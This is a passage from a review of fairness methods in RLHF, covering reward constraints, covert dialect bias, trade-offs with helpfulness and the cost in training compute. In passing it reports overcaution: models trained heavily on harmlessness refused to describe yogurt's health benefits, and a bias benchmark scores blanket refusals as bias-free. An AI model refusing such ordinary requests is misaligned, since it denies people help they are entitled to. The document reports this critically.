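The sweep can't test the theorem, because the theorem compares a policy trained with a fair reward to one trained with an ordinary reward, and the plot covers only the fair reward. The 2026 paper also says that fairness transfers more efficiently through the reward than through corrections made after training, but its language experiments don't include such a correction.

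Both versions include a few explanations from models tuned with FARO, which are the closest they come to showing free-form answers from a trained policy. One explanation in the draft is clearly a mistake. The reply to a question about two people fleeing before a bomb went off is that there is too little information to tell who "could not understand", which belongs to the wheelchair question.

### Evidence from trained policies

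Some researchers have trained the policy as well, though mostly on ordinary rewards. For his master's thesis, *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Models* (2025), Song fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model, and found that biases in a reward model can pass into the model trained on it. Li and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ryan and others, that RLHF improved language models' performance unevenly across parts of the world. Both results support FARO's claim that unfair rewards can cause unfair answers, but they don't establish its further claim that removing the unfairness from the reward also removes it from the answers. Song also proposes a fairness constraint, but he tested it on simulated robots, not on Phi-1.5.

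*Idea*, a short 2025 workshop paper, comes closest to testing the second half. It describes a reward model trained so that its scores reveal as little as possible about which category of harm a text belongs to, followed by PPO on that reward. It reports a smaller disparity after PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. This is encouraging, but the categories are kinds of harm, not groups of people. The method also adds an exploration bonus during PPO, so a fair comparison would need the same bonus with an ordinary reward. The paper lists larger models as an open challenge.

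*BiasGRPO* (2026) trains a policy against a reward model built to detect bias. It uses group relative policy optimization, which compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. Unlike FARO's reward, this one directly favours unbiased text. If the method works, it is evidence that RLHF can reduce bias when the reward penalises bias, which is a weaker claim than FARO's theorem.

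Optimisation can also create unfairness. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) reports that training on rewards from a diverse population can leave some users unserved. Its method, CurriPO, treats the users as a training curriculum, and most of its gains went to users whom ordinary training had left unserved. The experiments used simulated control tasks, and the paper leaves language models for future work.

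The most detailed evidence on language models concerns covert bias, meaning prejudice that appears when a prompt suggests someone's race without naming it. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether preference training removes it. They gave models tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in Standard American English, each followed by words such as "He is". For every trait t, such as "brilliant", they then computed

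association score = average of log [P(t after African American English) / P(t after Standard American English)]

A positive score means the model links the trait to speakers of African American English, and an unbiased model would score zero on every trait. Llama 3 8B linked both very good and very bad traits to African American English and neutral ones to Standard American English. DPO and two other training methods left this pattern largely unchanged, and so did longer training and different preference data. DPO raised the trait scores by 0.175 on average, but it did so for good and bad traits alike. When the two sets of tweets differed in meaning, almost every model associated less prestigious jobs with African American English.

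Overt bias, which Barnhart and colleagues measured by naming the person's race, was easier to change than covert bias. Fine-tuning on instructions before DPO reduced the average change in covert associations from 0.175 to 0.053. They also had GPT-3.5 translate about 75,000 preference examples into African American English. Training on these changed the associations somewhat, but the overall pattern persisted. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had far more training, came closest to treating good and bad traits alike, but it linked nearly all of them to Standard American English.

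The study was limited to models with seven or eight billion parameters, and training changed only a small set of add-on weights. The preference data covered harmlessness in general and contained little about dialect. None of the rewards had a fairness constraint, so the study doesn't show that FARO would fail. But it identifies a kind of bias that a fair reward could easily miss, because a reward model scores only the answers it is given, and people rarely write down covert prejudice where raters could reject it.

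Even a reward that treats both dialects identically can leave the bias in place or enlarge it. Suppose that before RLHF a model calls the writer "brilliant" 20% of the time when the text is in Standard American English and 10% of the time when it is in African American English. The reward gives "brilliant" a one-point advantage over the alternatives for both dialects. With β = 1, the exact solution raises the shares to 40% and 23%, and the gap grows from 10 points to 17. To close the gap, the reward would have to favour the word more strongly for African American English, which an equal-treatment constraint on the reward would discourage.

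### Training matched policies

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of FARO on a larger model. A larger model alone wouldn't settle whether fair rewards produce fair answers, though. That would require comparing policies that differ only in their reward, and this experiment is still missing.

Researchers could fit three reward models to the same PRISM data: an ordinary one, one with FARO's constraint, and an ordinary one stopped early so that it is no more accurate than FARO's. The early-stopped model is needed because a reward that separates answers less sharply changes the policy less, which can look like fairness. The researchers would then train a policy on each reward from the same starting model, using several values of β and several random seeds, and compare policies that had moved equally far from the reference policy.

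The policies would then answer BBQ's questions in their own words, along with pairs of prompts that differ only in dialect or in the race or gender of the person mentioned. People from each rater group would judge answers to everyday prompts, since FARO's constraint concerns raters. The reward models should not score the answers, because a policy could look fair just by satisfying the reward it was trained on. The study should also rerank ten samples with each reward. If reranking put the three rewards in the same order as training did, later studies could rely on reranking, which takes less compute.

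The human evaluation would have to be large. Suppose raters compare each policy's answers with the original model's, and the researchers measure the gap between two groups' win rates. To reliably detect that the fair reward narrows this gap by five percentage points, the researchers would need about 3,100 independent judgments from each group for each policy.

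## What fairness costs in helpfulness

A method can help the worst-off group and still make the model less useful overall. In the 80/20 example, suppose there is no KL penalty and each group values its favourite answer at 2.197 and the other at 0, which keeps the reward gaps the same as before. A model that always answers A gives the majority 2.197 and the minority 0, so average welfare is 0.8 × 2.197 = 1.758, the highest any policy can reach. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time, so both groups average 1.099, which is 37.5% less.

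The loss in average welfare depends on whether there is an answer that both groups find acceptable. If there is also a compromise answer, C, worth 1.5 to both groups, max-min training leads the model to always give C, because C gives the worse-off group more than the even split does. Average welfare is then 1.5, which is 14.7% below the maximum. If C were worth 1.758 or more, always giving C would also maximize average welfare, so fairness would cause no loss. If C were worth less than 1.099, max-min training would not lead the model to use it, and the loss would stay at 37.5%.

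The loss also depends on the sizes of the groups. Without a compromise, it is 9% for a 55/45 split and almost 50% for a 99/1 split. It is larger still if the minority is hard to please. If the minority values B at only 0.1, max-min answers B about 96% of the time to bring the two groups level, and average welfare falls by about 95%. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) has a similar result for algorithms that select people. It defines the price of fairness as the largest share of the best achievable utility that a fairness rule can take away, and proves that this share can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

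These percentages depend on the reward's zero point, which is arbitrary. Adding 3 to every reward in the first example leaves the absolute loss at 0.659 but lowers the percentage loss from 37.5% to 14%.

### Between the average and the worst case

A developer doesn't have to choose between the average and the minimum. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-group goal may be too conservative, and in an appendix they give group-robust DPO a setting, χ (chi), that blends the two:

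loss = (1 − χ) × Σ μ(g) × loss of group g + χ × largest group loss

During training, each group's weight is (1 − χ) μ(g) + χ α(g), where the μ(g) are fixed weights that add up to one and α(g) is a weight that rises with the group's loss. At χ = 0 this is ordinary training on a weighted average, and at χ = 1 it is pure worst-group training. With two groups, equal μ and χ = 0.5, each group's weight stays between 0.25 and 0.75, so the better-off group always counts in training.

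Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work, and the 80/20 example suggests that it could be awkward. If the same blend is applied to welfare without the compromise, and each group's μ equals its size, the best policy always answers A when χ is below 0.375 and splits evenly between A and B when it is above. A developer who tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 would see no change. With the compromise available, the best policy switches from A to C at 0.147. A KL penalty would make these changes gradual. If the two groups instead have equal μ and there is no compromise, every mix of A and B has the same weighted average, so any χ above zero gives an even split. The choice of μ can therefore matter more than the choice of χ.

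Economists describe such choices with the Pareto frontier. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) defines an outcome as Pareto optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The frontier is the set of all such outcomes. When A and B are the only answers, every mix of them is on the frontier, because more of A always helps the majority and hurts the minority. Adding C puts an even split between A and B inside the frontier, because always answering C would give each group 0.4 more.

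Moving a model along the Pareto frontier always makes someone worse off, but a model that starts inside the frontier can become fairer without making anyone worse off. Much of the disagreement about how much fairness reduces helpfulness comes from studies whose models start at different distances from the frontier.

### Lower satisfaction and lower ability

Helpfulness can fall in two ways. Raters may like the answers less on average, as in the example, or the model may become worse at tasks such as reasoning and reading for all users. Most fairness papers measure only one of these losses.

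*APPA* measures satisfaction under three ways of combining the rewards of several groups during PPO training: the plain average, the minimum, and a blend whose weights depend on how well the model has served each group so far. In the blend, a group whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight, but no group's weight falls to zero. In one test, Llama 3.2 3B ranked the possible answers to US opinion surveys. The minimum rule gave an average score of 0.434 and a worst-group score of 0.294, while the blend gave 0.499 and 0.285. Compared with the blend, the minimum rule raised the worst-group score by 0.009 but lowered the average by 0.065, or 13%.

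On surveys from different countries, however, the minimum rule scored below the blend on both the average and the worst group, for all three models tested. The rule is meant to raise the worst group's score, so its lower average in those runs was a result of poor training rather than a trade-off for fairness. With the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, the minimum rule did have the higher average in one task (0.823 against 0.780). All these scores measure how closely a model matches another model's predictions of each group's survey answers, not whether people find its answers helpful.

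*MixDPO* (2026) reports gains for subgroups with no loss in the average. It changes DPO to let the strength of preferences vary across the data, and measures the margin by which the trained model favours the answers people chose. This margin rose both when every subgroup counted equally and when larger subgroups counted for more, with the largest gains on PRISM, the dataset where raters differ most. However, a larger margin only shows more confident agreement with recorded choices, and the models had at most 2.8 billion parameters. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* studies how to choose among finished models, and reports that protecting the worst-served group left the best-served groups modestly worse off.

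Loss of general ability is often called the alignment tax. InstructGPT is the usual example, because RLHF lowered its scores on some tests of reading comprehension and sentence completion. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that such results are specific to one training recipe and one set of tests, and are not evidence of a fundamental limit. Work on reducing bias supports this view, since the loss varies widely between methods. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) found that five earlier methods often made models substantially worse at general reasoning, while its own method, which strengthens the neurons that respond to knowledge about bias, mostly avoided the loss. *FairReason* (2025), which studied models that handle images as well as text, found that one range of mixes of training examples reduced bias while preserving most of the reasoning ability.

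*Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) adapted five psychological techniques for reducing prejudice in people. Its best results combined an average bias of 2% with 90% accuracy on reasoning tests. Measuring any loss of accuracy also requires the same model's score before the intervention.

Some fairness measures can't detect a loss of helpfulness. *BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of reducing bias and scored each model by the share of its answers that were free of bias. Asking the model to reason step by step raised Qwen 2.5's score on BBQ from 44% to 87%. But the test used only BBQ's ambiguous questions and counted a refusal as free of bias, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. FARO's accuracy on BBQ has a similar weakness as a measure of helpfulness, because the right answer to the ambiguous questions is always that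 nobody can tell.

### When helpfulness is one of the competing goals

Other researchers apply fairness to the goals of training instead of to groups of people. Helpfulness is then one of the goals the method has to balance, so any loss of helpfulness appears directly in the results.

An early example is Fast RL, which Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Optimizing Language Models with Fair and Stable Reward Composition in Reinforcement Learning*. It trains on a weighted sum of several rewards and updates each weight by

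w(i) ← w(i) × exp(−λ × reward i), then rescales so that the weights add up to one

If two rewards have equal starting weights and values of 0.8 and 0.2, and λ is 1, their weights become 0.35 and 0.65. The policy then trains harder on the lower reward, which is the max-min rule again. Li and colleagues show that their objective equals the average reward minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is always 1 with two rewards, but with three or more it depends on the rewards themselves, so the objective doesn't trade average quality for balance at a fixed rate.

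One test of Fast RL used LLaMA-7B, with a reward for helpfulness and a penalty for harm, and compared it with a baseline that gave the two equal weight. Fast RL's answers beat the starting model's on helpfulness 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the baseline, and 44.9% of its answers were safe, compared with 44.3%. GPT-4 rated Fast RL's answers better than the starting model's 20.5% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the baseline, and rated most of the rest as ties. The GPT-4 percentages are multiples of 0.5, which suggests that the test had 200 prompts. If so, the difference is seven answers and could be chance. In a question-answering test with a smaller model, completeness rose from 0.226 to 0.243, relevance stayed the same and factuality fell from 0.823 to 0.822.

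Balance therefore seemed to involve almost no loss, but the baselines used fixed weights that nobody had tuned for these runs, and other fixed weights might have done as well. In a dialogue test with GPT-2, Li and colleagues also found that the best overall score was lower with three rewards than with two, and they suggest that the goals may have conflicted. Human raters did not judge the answers.

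In *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, the resource to be shared out is the reward margin, meaning the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Training then favours an even spread of margins, which the paper usually measures with Jain's index:

J = (sum of margins)² / (number of margins × sum of squared margins)

Margins of 2 and 2 give an index of 1, and margins of 1 and 3 give 0.8. One version of the method adds this measure to the usual objective with a weight, and another multiplies the two. (As printed, the multiplied version needs a negative exponent to reward evenness, because the log-likelihood it multiplies is negative.)

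The reward models lost hardly any accuracy overall. On held-out comparisons, an ordinary reward model was right 73.8% of the time, the added version 73.6% and the multiplied version 74.0%. But on one set of difficult chat comparisons, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 53.3% with the multiplied version. With DPO, the trained policies became more helpful. The table gives their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and their scores out of ten on MT-Bench. Both benchmarks use a language model as the judge.

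| Training | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 16.71% / 6.46 | 18.93% / 6.59 |
| DPO, fairness added | 20.48% / 6.70 | 21.05% / 7.24 |
| DPO, fairness multiplied | 21.10% / 6.58 | 19.72% / 7.00 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 20.87% / 6.48 | 19.95% / 7.05 |

The last row helps explain the gains. A simple penalty on long answers, with no fairness term, achieved most of the improvement on AlpacaEval 2. Ordinary DPO tends to reward length regardless of quality, and evening out the margins seems to correct part of that fault. The unfairness in this paper is mostly between long and short answers, or between data about helpfulness and data about harm. Its brief test of social bias covered the reward models but not the policies. The results are good evidence that ordinary DPO can be improved, but they show little about how much helpfulness a model loses by treating groups of people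 fairly.

As the weight on the fairness term rose from 0 to 0.15, performance improved and then declined, and the paper uses a weight of 0.1.

The most recent of these methods, from October 2026, lets users set the balance. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, trained a single model to follow weights written in the prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. Earlier methods drew the training weights from a fixed distribution, which can neglect balances that are hard to satisfy. If 20% of the balances are hard, a change that adds one point on the easy ones and loses one point on the hard ones raises the average by 0.6, so ordinary training would reinforce it. Lee and colleagues use an adversary to shift the distribution towards the weights on which the model currently does worst. The adversary scores each answer by roughly its rank within the batch, so that a reward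 with a larger numerical scale doesn't dominate.

They trained Llama 2 7B with their method and compared it with four other methods on pairs of goals. The table shows the method's lowest and average scores across the balances tested between the two goals, each beside the best result among the other methods.

| Goals | Worst balance: adversary / best rival | Average: adversary / best rival |
|---|---|---|
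| Harmless and helpful | 0.76 / 0.41 | 1.32 / 1.12 |
| Humorous and helpful | 1.08 / 0.67 | 1.51 / 1.23 |
| Brief and faithful summaries | −0.28 / −0.18 | 0.60 / 0.67 |

For the first two pairs, the worst case and the average both improved, so protecting the worst-served balance did not visibly reduce average performance. The adversary accounts for only part of the improvement. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with fixed distributions, the results were only modestly worse for harmless and helpful answers, though the difference was larger for humour. On summaries, the method scored worse than a competing method on both measures. The two goals there are almost unrelated, which limits how much an adversary can help.

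Their examples show what a compromise can look like. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the model gives a plain list if all the weight is on helpfulness and refuses if all of it is on harmlessness. At equal weights, it still gives the list but adds advice to check local laws and get a licence, so the answer loses almost no helpfulness.

Other losses in helpfulness did not make the models safer. On one dataset, models trained with a heavy weight on harmlessness refused even to describe the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, but a separate harmlessness model that was not used in training scored them poorly.

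Goals are easier to balance than groups of people in one respect, because each user of Lee and colleagues' model picks a balance without imposing it on others. The method is therefore closer to serving groups separately than to choosing one policy for everyone.

### When fairness is free

Both claims about how fairness affects helpfulness can be true, because they use different baselines. Suppose that before training, a model in the 80/20 example answers A 40% of the time, B 40% of the time, and gives a useless answer otherwise. Each group gets 0.879. Max-min training eliminates the useless answers and brings both groups to 1.099. That is 25% more than they got from the original model, so fairness seems to increase helpfulness. But the average is 37.5% lower than under the policy with the highest average.

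If the baseline is already the best possible policy for the average, then by definition fairness can't raise the average, and it lowers the average whenever the two goals favour different policies. Real models fall short of that baseline because they learn from noisy ratings, pick up habits such as excessive length, and stop training early, so they can usually be improved for everyone. The gains in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF* fit this explanation. It may also explain why MaxMin-RLHF improved results for minorities on Tulu2 without lowering them for the majority. A utilitarian would reply that training on the average of the same rewards could have produced the same improvements, and perhaps larger ones. *APPA* roughly tests this, although its average counts every group equally whatever its size.

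Serving the groups separately also changes how much helpfulness is lost to fairness. In the 80/20 example, it gives an average of 2.197, 25% more than always answering A.

No such argument applies to general abilities such as reasoning and reading, because they are not part of the objective that fairness competes with. Whether a fairness method damages them depends on what else it changes in the model. The evidence so far suggests that developers can avoid this damage, but they have to test for it separately.

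Developers can estimate part of the loss in helpfulness before training. Lee and colleagues generated answers with a model that had not been trained for either goal, scored them with both reward models, and counted how often the two reward models ranked a pair of answers the same way. Reward models for unrelated goals would agree half the time. Agreement was only 26% for helpfulness and harmlessness, 36% to 38% for humour and helpfulness, and 44% for the two summary goals. The same test would work with one reward model per group.

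Rankings alone, however, do not show whether an answer is a good compromise. Among the answers A, B and C, the majority ranks A over C over B and the minority ranks B over C over A, so the groups disagree about every pair. These rankings are the same whether C is worth 1.5 or 0.5 to both groups, but max-min reduces helpfulness by 14.7% in the first case and 37.5% in the second. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs to know how much each group likes its second choice.

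## What fairness costs in training compute

Raheem and other supporters of correcting answers after training argue that even developers who accept some loss of helpfulness may reject a fairness method because training takes too much compute. Most of that compute goes to RLHF itself, and a company that already trains its models with RLHF would use it anyway. Such a company needs to know how much compute a fairness rule adds.

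Making training fairer can add almost no compute, or several times the compute of the original run. The amount depends more on the size of the reward models and the number of times the developer repeats the training than on the fairness rule.

### Operations per generated token

Running a language model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Training on the token takes about 6N operations, 2N to run the model and 4N to compute how each parameter should change. PPO, the usual RLHF algorithm, also trains a critic, a network that predicts the final reward from an unfinished answer.

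Suppose the policy, the reference policy and the critic each have N parameters, and there are K reward models with R parameters each. Each token the policy generates during training then requires the following computation.

| Work | Operations |
|---|---|
| The policy writes the token | 2N |
| The reference policy computes the token's probability, for the KL penalty | 2N |
| The critic predicts the reward | 2N |
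| The reward models read the answer | 2KR |
| PPO trains the policy | 6N |
| PPO trains the critic | 6N |

The total is 18N + 2KR. With one reward model as large as the policy, that is 20N. MaxMin-RLHF with four groups needs four reward models, which raises the total to 26N, or 30% more. If each reward model is a tenth of the policy's size, going from one to four raises the total from 18.2N to 18.8N, about 3%.

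These percentages depend on the rest of the algorithm. PPO often trains several times on each batch of answers, but the reward models read each answer only once. With four training passes, going from one to four policy-sized reward models adds 11% to the compute instead of 30%. Group relative policy optimization has no critic, which saves 8N, so the three extra reward models raise the total from 12N to 18N, or by 50%. This is still fewer operations than ordinary PPO needs with one policy-sized reward model.

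By the formula, fairness training adds a smaller percentage of compute as the policy grows, provided the reward models stay the same size. Three extra reward models with 7 billion parameters each add about 3% to the compute for training a 70-billion-parameter policy, and about 0.3% for a policy ten times larger. This runs counter to the common claim that fairness training takes too much compute for very large models in particular.

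Small reward models have worked for large policies. Ouyang and colleagues trained the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT with a reward model and a critic of 6 billion parameters each. By the same count, three more reward models of that size would have added about 2% to the compute.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much accuracy a small reward model loses. Averaged over seven tests, the best 8-billion-parameter model that outputs only a score chose the better answer 68.7% of the time, compared with 71.8% for one with 70 billion parameters. The two models come from different developers, so size may not explain the whole gap. The average could also hide a larger loss of accuracy on groups with unusual preferences and little data, which are the groups the extra reward models are meant to serve.

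### Memory and waiting time

At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-parameter reward model takes about 140 GB, which is more than one 80 GB GPU can hold. Networks being trained need far more memory, typically 16 bytes per parameter, because the optimiser stores several numbers for each one. A 70-billion-parameter policy and a critic of the same size therefore take about 1,120 GB each. Adding one reward model and a reference policy, at 140 GB each, brings the total for PPO to about 2,520 GB, plus working memory. Using four reward models instead of one adds 420 GB, or 17%. If the three extra models had 7 billion parameters each, they would add only 42 GB.

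Extra models also make it harder to keep the hardware busy. According to *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026), giving each model its own GPUs leaves some of them idle while they wait for another stage to finish, but models that share GPUs can run out of memory or lose time switching. Dedicated hardware is especially wasteful for a reward model, which runs only briefly in each training step.

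The operation count omits this idle time. It also treats all operations as equally fast, although generation is much slower than the rest. The policy generates an answer one token at a time, whereas a reward model can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba timed one training step of group relative policy optimization at two model sizes.

| Part of the step | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
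|---|---|---|
| Generating answers | 95 s | 376 s |
| Computing probabilities and the KL penalty | 21 s | 91 s |
| Updating the policy | 36 s | 184 s |
| Saving logs | 4 s | 4 s |
| Whole step | 156 s | 655 s |

Generation accounts for at most a fifth of the operations, but it took about 60% of the time. Scoring took only 2 seconds and overlapped with other work, but this run had no learned reward model. The program only checked whether the trained model had picked the same answer as a human.

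The table still allows a rough estimate for learned reward models, because computing probabilities also requires running a model over finished answers. If the 21 seconds covered one run of a 7-billion-parameter model over all the answers, going from one to four reward models of that size would lengthen the step by about 36%. If it covered two runs, one for the policy and one for the reference policy, the increase would be 19%. The 32-billion-parameter figures give almost the same range. Both estimates are below the 50% from the operation count because generation takes up so much of the step's time.

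Finding the lowest average takes almost no time once every group has its scores. Park, Chae and colleagues (2026) timed a more complicated calculation in *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression*, where the reward for each of a model's 12 numerical predictions for a question depends on all the others. It took 83 milliseconds of a 207.9-second training step, or 0.04%, and 302 milliseconds with 48 predictions per question. Taking the minimum of four averages should be faster.

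Better engineering can offset the cost of several reward models. In one test by Wei and colleagues, about 22% of GPU time went on processing the same prompts repeatedly, because the policy generated four answers to each. Their system removes this repetition and releases idle GPUs, which reduced the cost of training by up to 44.8%. If a run achieved that saving and four policy-sized reward models then added 30% to the reduced cost, the run would still cost 28% less than the original.

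Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to write critiques of two answers, and rewarded it when its critiques resembled those of human raters. GPT-5 mini made the comparison where human critiques existed, and a second learned model, updated at every step, estimated the reward elsewhere. This scoring raised the step time by 85% for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one when it waited for generation to finish, and by 26% and 17% when the two ran at the same time.

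That experiment had a single set of rewards. If each group's reward model were as large as the policy and wrote its own critique, the same length as the answer, each additional group would add about 95 seconds to the 7-billion-parameter step. Going from one group to four would then more than double the step, from 251 to 536 seconds. Fairness between groups adds little training time mainly when each reward model only reads an answer and returns a number.

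### Work before and around the main run

Some of the extra compute for fairness is used outside the PPO step, such as in training reward models. Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons, each between two 500-token answers (100 million tokens in total), and PPO then generates a million answers of the same length. If the reward model is as large as the policy, one pass of reward training takes 6% as many operations as the PPO run. If it is a tenth of the size, one pass takes 0.7%.

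If the dataset records each rater's group, training separate reward models takes no more operations than training a single one, because each comparison trains only one of them. Sorting raters into unknown groups takes more. In each round of Chakraborty and colleagues' procedure, all K reward models score each comparison and one trains on it, which takes (2K + 6)R operations per token, assuming one training pass per round. With two groups and the four rounds their experiment needed, the total is 40R, compared with 6R for ordinary reward training. In the example, that total is 40% of the PPO run's compute with policy-sized reward models and about 4% with small ones. A developer who doesn't know how many groups to look for would also have to repeat the procedure for each number tried.

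FARO can take much more compute because it retrains the reward model in every round. In the example, 20 rounds take 120% as many operations as the PPO run if the reward model is as large as the policy, and 13% as many if it is a tenth of the size. Halving the part of FARO's error bound that depends on the number of rounds takes 80 rounds, which raises these figures to 480% and 53%.

Choi and colleagues' random restarts would discard everything a language model had learned before reward training, so a practical version would start each round from a pretrained model instead. Continuing from the previous round could probably save more compute, since the multipliers often change little between rounds. The published guarantee depends on how close each round gets to its minimum, and a continued round might get close sooner. The constraints add almost no compute because they need only averages and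 subtractions.

A fairness rule may also slow convergence, for instance if successive max-min updates favor different groups and partly cancel out. Small groups make this worse, because a group that supplies 1% of the data contributes only two or three examples to a batch of 256, and any estimate of its score from that batch is very noisy.

Slower convergence can easily add more compute than the extra scoring. If PPO needs 50% more steps, it uses an extra 10N FLOPs for every token in the original run, while scoring with three more policy-sized reward models adds 6N.

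*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* provides a useful way to measure such a slowdown. In that study, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found that a model's score on held-out maths problems follows a curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / [1 + (M/C)^b]

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and b controls how steep the curve is. Because the score depends on the ratio of M to C, a fairness rule that raised M by half would require 50% more compute to reach any given score. If the rule lowered the highest score the model could reach, no amount of compute would restore it. A developer could fit this curve with and without a fairness rule to separate the extra compute the rule requires from any permanent loss of quality.

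Small groups also need more ratings, which cost money rather than compute. Choi and colleagues note that more computation can shrink part of FARO's error, but reducing the rest requires balanced data. If a group makes up 1% of raters, a developer who recruits at random must pay for 100,000 comparisons to get 1,000 from that group. The developer could pay for only those 1,000 by recruiting the group's members directly, if they can be found. Training on the extra comparisons takes very little compute in either case.

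Repeating the whole training run usually uses the most compute. A developer who tries five fairness tolerances, with three random seeds for each, trains 15 policies. At 20N per run, the 15 runs use 300N for each token in a single run, while three extra reward models add only 6N. Trying out FARO's tolerances on the reward model alone takes less compute, but a fair reward may not produce a fair policy, so the developer still has to train and test some policies.

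### The size of real runs

Reinforcement learning runs vary widely in how much compute they use. Park and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on four H100 GPUs for one to two days, or roughly 100 to 200 GPU-hours per run. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues, published in October 2025, used 100,000 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters.

A 30% increase on a run of that size would add 30,000 GPU-hours, and a 3% increase would add 3,000. The comparison isn't exact because Khatri and colleagues trained on problems with checkable answers, without a critic, a reference policy or a learned reward model. Their algorithm therefore needs only 8N operations per token, and adding four reward models the size of the policy would double that number.

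Even doubling the compute for reinforcement learning can add little to the total used to build a model. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute, so doubling it would have added another 3.75%. The share may be higher for newer models. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. If reinforcement learning comes to use about as much compute as pre-training, a 30% increase will be large in absolute terms.

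The study by Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its two largest runs took about 150,000, leaving at least 250,000 for other experiments, many of which compared training designs. A company that chose a fairness rule as carefully could also use more compute to compare rules than to do the final run.

Small trial runs can reduce the compute this takes. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run and closely predicted the rest. They also found that some methods that look better at small scale do worse with more compute, so a developer should extrapolate the curves instead of picking the method that scores best early on. It is unclear whether this would work for fairness, because their curves describe an average score. The lowest group score may be less regular, since a different group can become the worst off partway through training.

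The fairness methods have mostly been tested on much smaller models. The largest ranged from 1.5 billion parameters for SharedRep-RLHF to 7 billion for MaxMin-RLHF, with group-robust DPO and FARO in between. The compute per training step is predictable for larger models, but these tests can't show whether a max-min objective stays stable in a policy ten or a hundred times larger, or how many more steps it needs at that size. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT on pooled ratings, so it isn't an example of a fairness method used in production.

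### Cheaper ways to train

Group-robust DPO avoids most of this extra compute. Updating its group weights takes a few operations in a training step that needs billions, so training takes about as much compute as ordinary DPO unless the weighting slows convergence.

DPO takes little more compute than plain fine-tuning. In *RLHF in an SFT Way*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) timed one pass through the training data for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on four A100 GPUs. Plain fine-tuning took about 28 minutes and 31 GB of memory per GPU. DPO took about 32 minutes and 39 GB, because it also runs the reference policy. Group relative policy optimization, which generates new answers as it trains, took 3 hours and 8 minutes for the same model. Choosing DPO over online reinforcement learning therefore saved far more compute than any fairness rule in this section's PPO count would add.

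Du and colleagues propose another offline method, which fine-tunes the model on existing answers and gives more weight to those with high rewards. The method took 37 minutes. On tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, its average reward was slightly higher than that of group relative policy optimization for Llama (61.5 against 60.3) and slightly lower for a Qwen model (67.3 against 68.2). Because the method computes and stores all the rewards before training, a developer could score the answers once for each group and then try different group weights without running the reward models again. Du and colleagues did not test this, and the policy would learn only from the stored answers, which might not include a good compromise between the groups.

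Developers who prefer PPO can reduce the compute needed for scoring. If the groups share the body of one reward model and differ only in its last layer, one forward pass over an answer gives every group's score. SharedRep-RLHF, by Mukherjee and colleagues, uses a form of reward that allows this. The operation count is then 18N + 2R for any number of groups, so four groups need about as much compute as one.

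Separate reward models don't have to score every answer either, because MaxMin-RLHF needs all the groups' scores only to find the lowest average. It could use all four reward models on a tenth of the answers, then score the rest with the worst-off group's model alone. With policy-sized reward models, this would reduce the total from 26N to 20.6N. But each average would have about three times the sampling error, so training would sometimes favour the wrong group.

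Adapters mainly save memory. A developer can keep one fixed 140 GB copy of a 70-billion-parameter model and attach different small sets of weights to make it act as the policy, the critic or any group's reward model. With four groups, separate models would need about 2,940 GB. Adapters also reduce training compute from 6N to about 4N operations per token, because the fixed weights need no updates. Each reward model must still process every answer, so scoring takes as much compute as before. Adapters may also limit how much training can change the model, which might be one reason covert bias persisted in Barnhart and colleagues' models.

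### Training once or correcting every answer

An extra PPO run takes 20N operations per training token. A method that doubles the compute used to generate answers adds 2N operations for every token the model serves to users. The extra run therefore adds less compute than this method once the model has served more than ten tokens for each training token.

The table gives this break-even point for other cases. The right-hand column is for a method that needs ten times as much compute for generation, roughly the factor by which RMOD slowed its model.

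| What training adds | Break-even if generation cost doubles | Break-even if it rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Three small reward models in a run already planned (0.6N) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| Three policy-sized reward models in a run already planned (6N) | 3 | 0.3 |
| One extra run (20N) | 10 | 1.1 |
| Fifteen extra runs (300N) | 150 | 17 |

In the earlier example, PPO generates 500 million tokens, so one extra run saves as much compute as it uses after 5 billion served tokens. A small service that produces 10 million tokens a day would reach that point in 500 days, while one that produces 10 billion a day would reach it in half a day.

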